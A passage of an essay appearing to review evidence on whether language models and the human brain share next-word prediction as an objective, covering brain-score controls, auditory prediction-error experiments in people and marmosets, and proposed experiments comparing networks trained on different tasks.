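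The best-performing controls included the model's own activity, shifted in time so it no longer matched the story, and random numbers that drift as slowly as the model's activity. Brain activity also drifts slowly, and two slowly drifting signals can rise and fall together for a while even if they are unrelated. A study without such controls could mistake the resulting correlation for a shared representation of language.

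However, only 35 of Jia's 414 tests gave a positive correlation with the recordings. Azizpour and colleagues found positive correlations at every ECoG electrode in the podcast data, so Jia's analysis may have missed a signal that others can detect. To check that the tests could be passed, Jia used one brain recording in place of the model to predict another. This worked for one dataset but not for a set of podcast recordings, where the test may have been too insensitive for any model to pass. The study gives good reason to use better controls, but it doesn't show that earlier matches were illusory.

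Defenders have also produced new evidence. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) splits a model's activity into features and adds each word's surprisal as another feature, to separate a brain region's response to unexpected words from its response to their meaning. It finds that the model's main, general features predict brain responses, rather than features peculiar to that model. This answers the worry that the regression exploits accidental details of a large network, but not Antonello and Huth's objection, because they think general features explain the match.

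*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* finds that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the order in time of activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, and presents this as evidence of shared computational principles. Because the result concerns the order of processing, it is harder to attribute to a vague overlap in content. But a translation model might also work from simple features to more complex ones, so we would need to know whether its layers show the same sequence.

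### Do brains compute prediction errors?

The principle is shared only if the brain also follows it. Much of the evidence comes from oddball experiments, in which people or animals hear a repeated pattern of sounds that is occasionally broken. After three identical tones, a different fourth tone produces a stronger response, as it would if the brain were signalling a prediction error. But neurons respond less and less to a repeated sound, which is called adaptation. A new tone could produce a strong response simply because the neurons that detect it have not adapted.

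Researchers can separate these explanations by making the change itself predictable. Suppose someone repeatedly hears three low tones followed by a high one, and then hears four low tones. The fourth low tone breaks the pattern, so a system that has learned the pattern should produce a prediction error. If the brain were only adapting to repeated tones, its response should be weak, because the low tone has just been repeated.

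*Constructing the hierarchy of predictive auditory sequences in the marmoset brain* tested both kinds of surprise in marmosets. Early auditory regions responded to changes from one tone to the next, while higher regions, including the prefrontal cortex, responded to breaks in the longer pattern. The monkeys' brains also responded when an expected tone was missing, which is hard to explain by adaptation, so this is some of the better evidence for prediction. The study also distinguished error signals, which seemed to travel up the hierarchy, from updated predictions, which seemed to travel down.

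Other results fit the theory less well. Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, had ten language models read 31 papers and score how far each supported three hypotheses: that predictions suppress responses, that errors travel up the hierarchy, and that this happens throughout the brain. The average scores were positive for all three but lowest for the third. They were also lower for breaks in longer patterns than for simple changes of tone, which is a problem for the theory because the longer patterns test it better. The findings of a 2025 paper by Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues differed most from the rest, mainly on these longer patterns.

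We shouldn't use these scores to judge whether the theory is true. The 31 papers include theoretical works by its proponents, and the language models scored what each paper concluded, not how good its evidence was. One experiment that contradicts the theory could matter more than several papers that support it.

Even good evidence that the brain produces prediction errors in response to tones would not show how people learn language. The N400 may be an error signal for language, but it could also reflect the extra work of retrieving an unexpected word's meaning and fitting it into the sentence. Like surprisal, the size of the response doesn't indicate what the listener expected instead. To support predictive coding, researchers would need to find separate neurons for predictions and errors in language regions and show that the errors change the connections between neurons.

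### Separating a shared objective from shared statistics

Researchers could test whether the objective matters by training networks of the same architecture and size on the same text, but for different tasks, such as predicting the next word, translating, or unscrambling sentences. They would then compare brain scores among networks whose features are equally useful for reproducing those of other language models, by Antonello and Huth's measure. If the next-word network still matched the brain better, the general usefulness of its features couldn't be the reason. If all the networks matched equally well, the brain scores would give no reason to prefer prediction as the brain's objective.

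The tests would need to include untrained networks and the time-shifted controls that Jia used. They would also need to keep the passages used to fit the regression well apart from those used to test it. It would also help to choose sentences on which the networks differ most, as Schrimpf and colleagues suggest. In 2021 they considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch for such a comparison. They also warned that engineers had developed architectures such as the transformer partly by seeing which ones predicted words well, so even a network trained only to translate may have an architecture shaped by next-word prediction.

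Researchers could also change what listeners expect without changing what they hear. Before playing a story to two groups, they could tell one group that the café in it has run out of tea. Several minutes later, both groups would hear the same recording of a character beginning an order with "a cup of". The sounds and neighbouring words would be identical, so a difference in brain activity before the next word would be hard to attribute to either. However, the groups would also remember different facts about the café, and that could also affect their brain activity. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the difference grows just before the drink is named and is absent at other points in the story.

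In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. Language models already offer the first kind, since they show that a system can learn a great deal about language from prediction alone. For the second kind, Suzuki and Sugawara require a model to receive the same sort of input as people, behave broadly as people do, and transform that input in a way that corresponds to how the brain does it. They think current models don't meet these requirements.

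Comparing the matched networks with brain recordings could show that prediction produces more brain-like features than translation does, which would support a shared objective. But because all the networks would learn by backpropagation, a better match for one of them would not indicate whether the brain learns by backpropagation, predictive coding or some other method.
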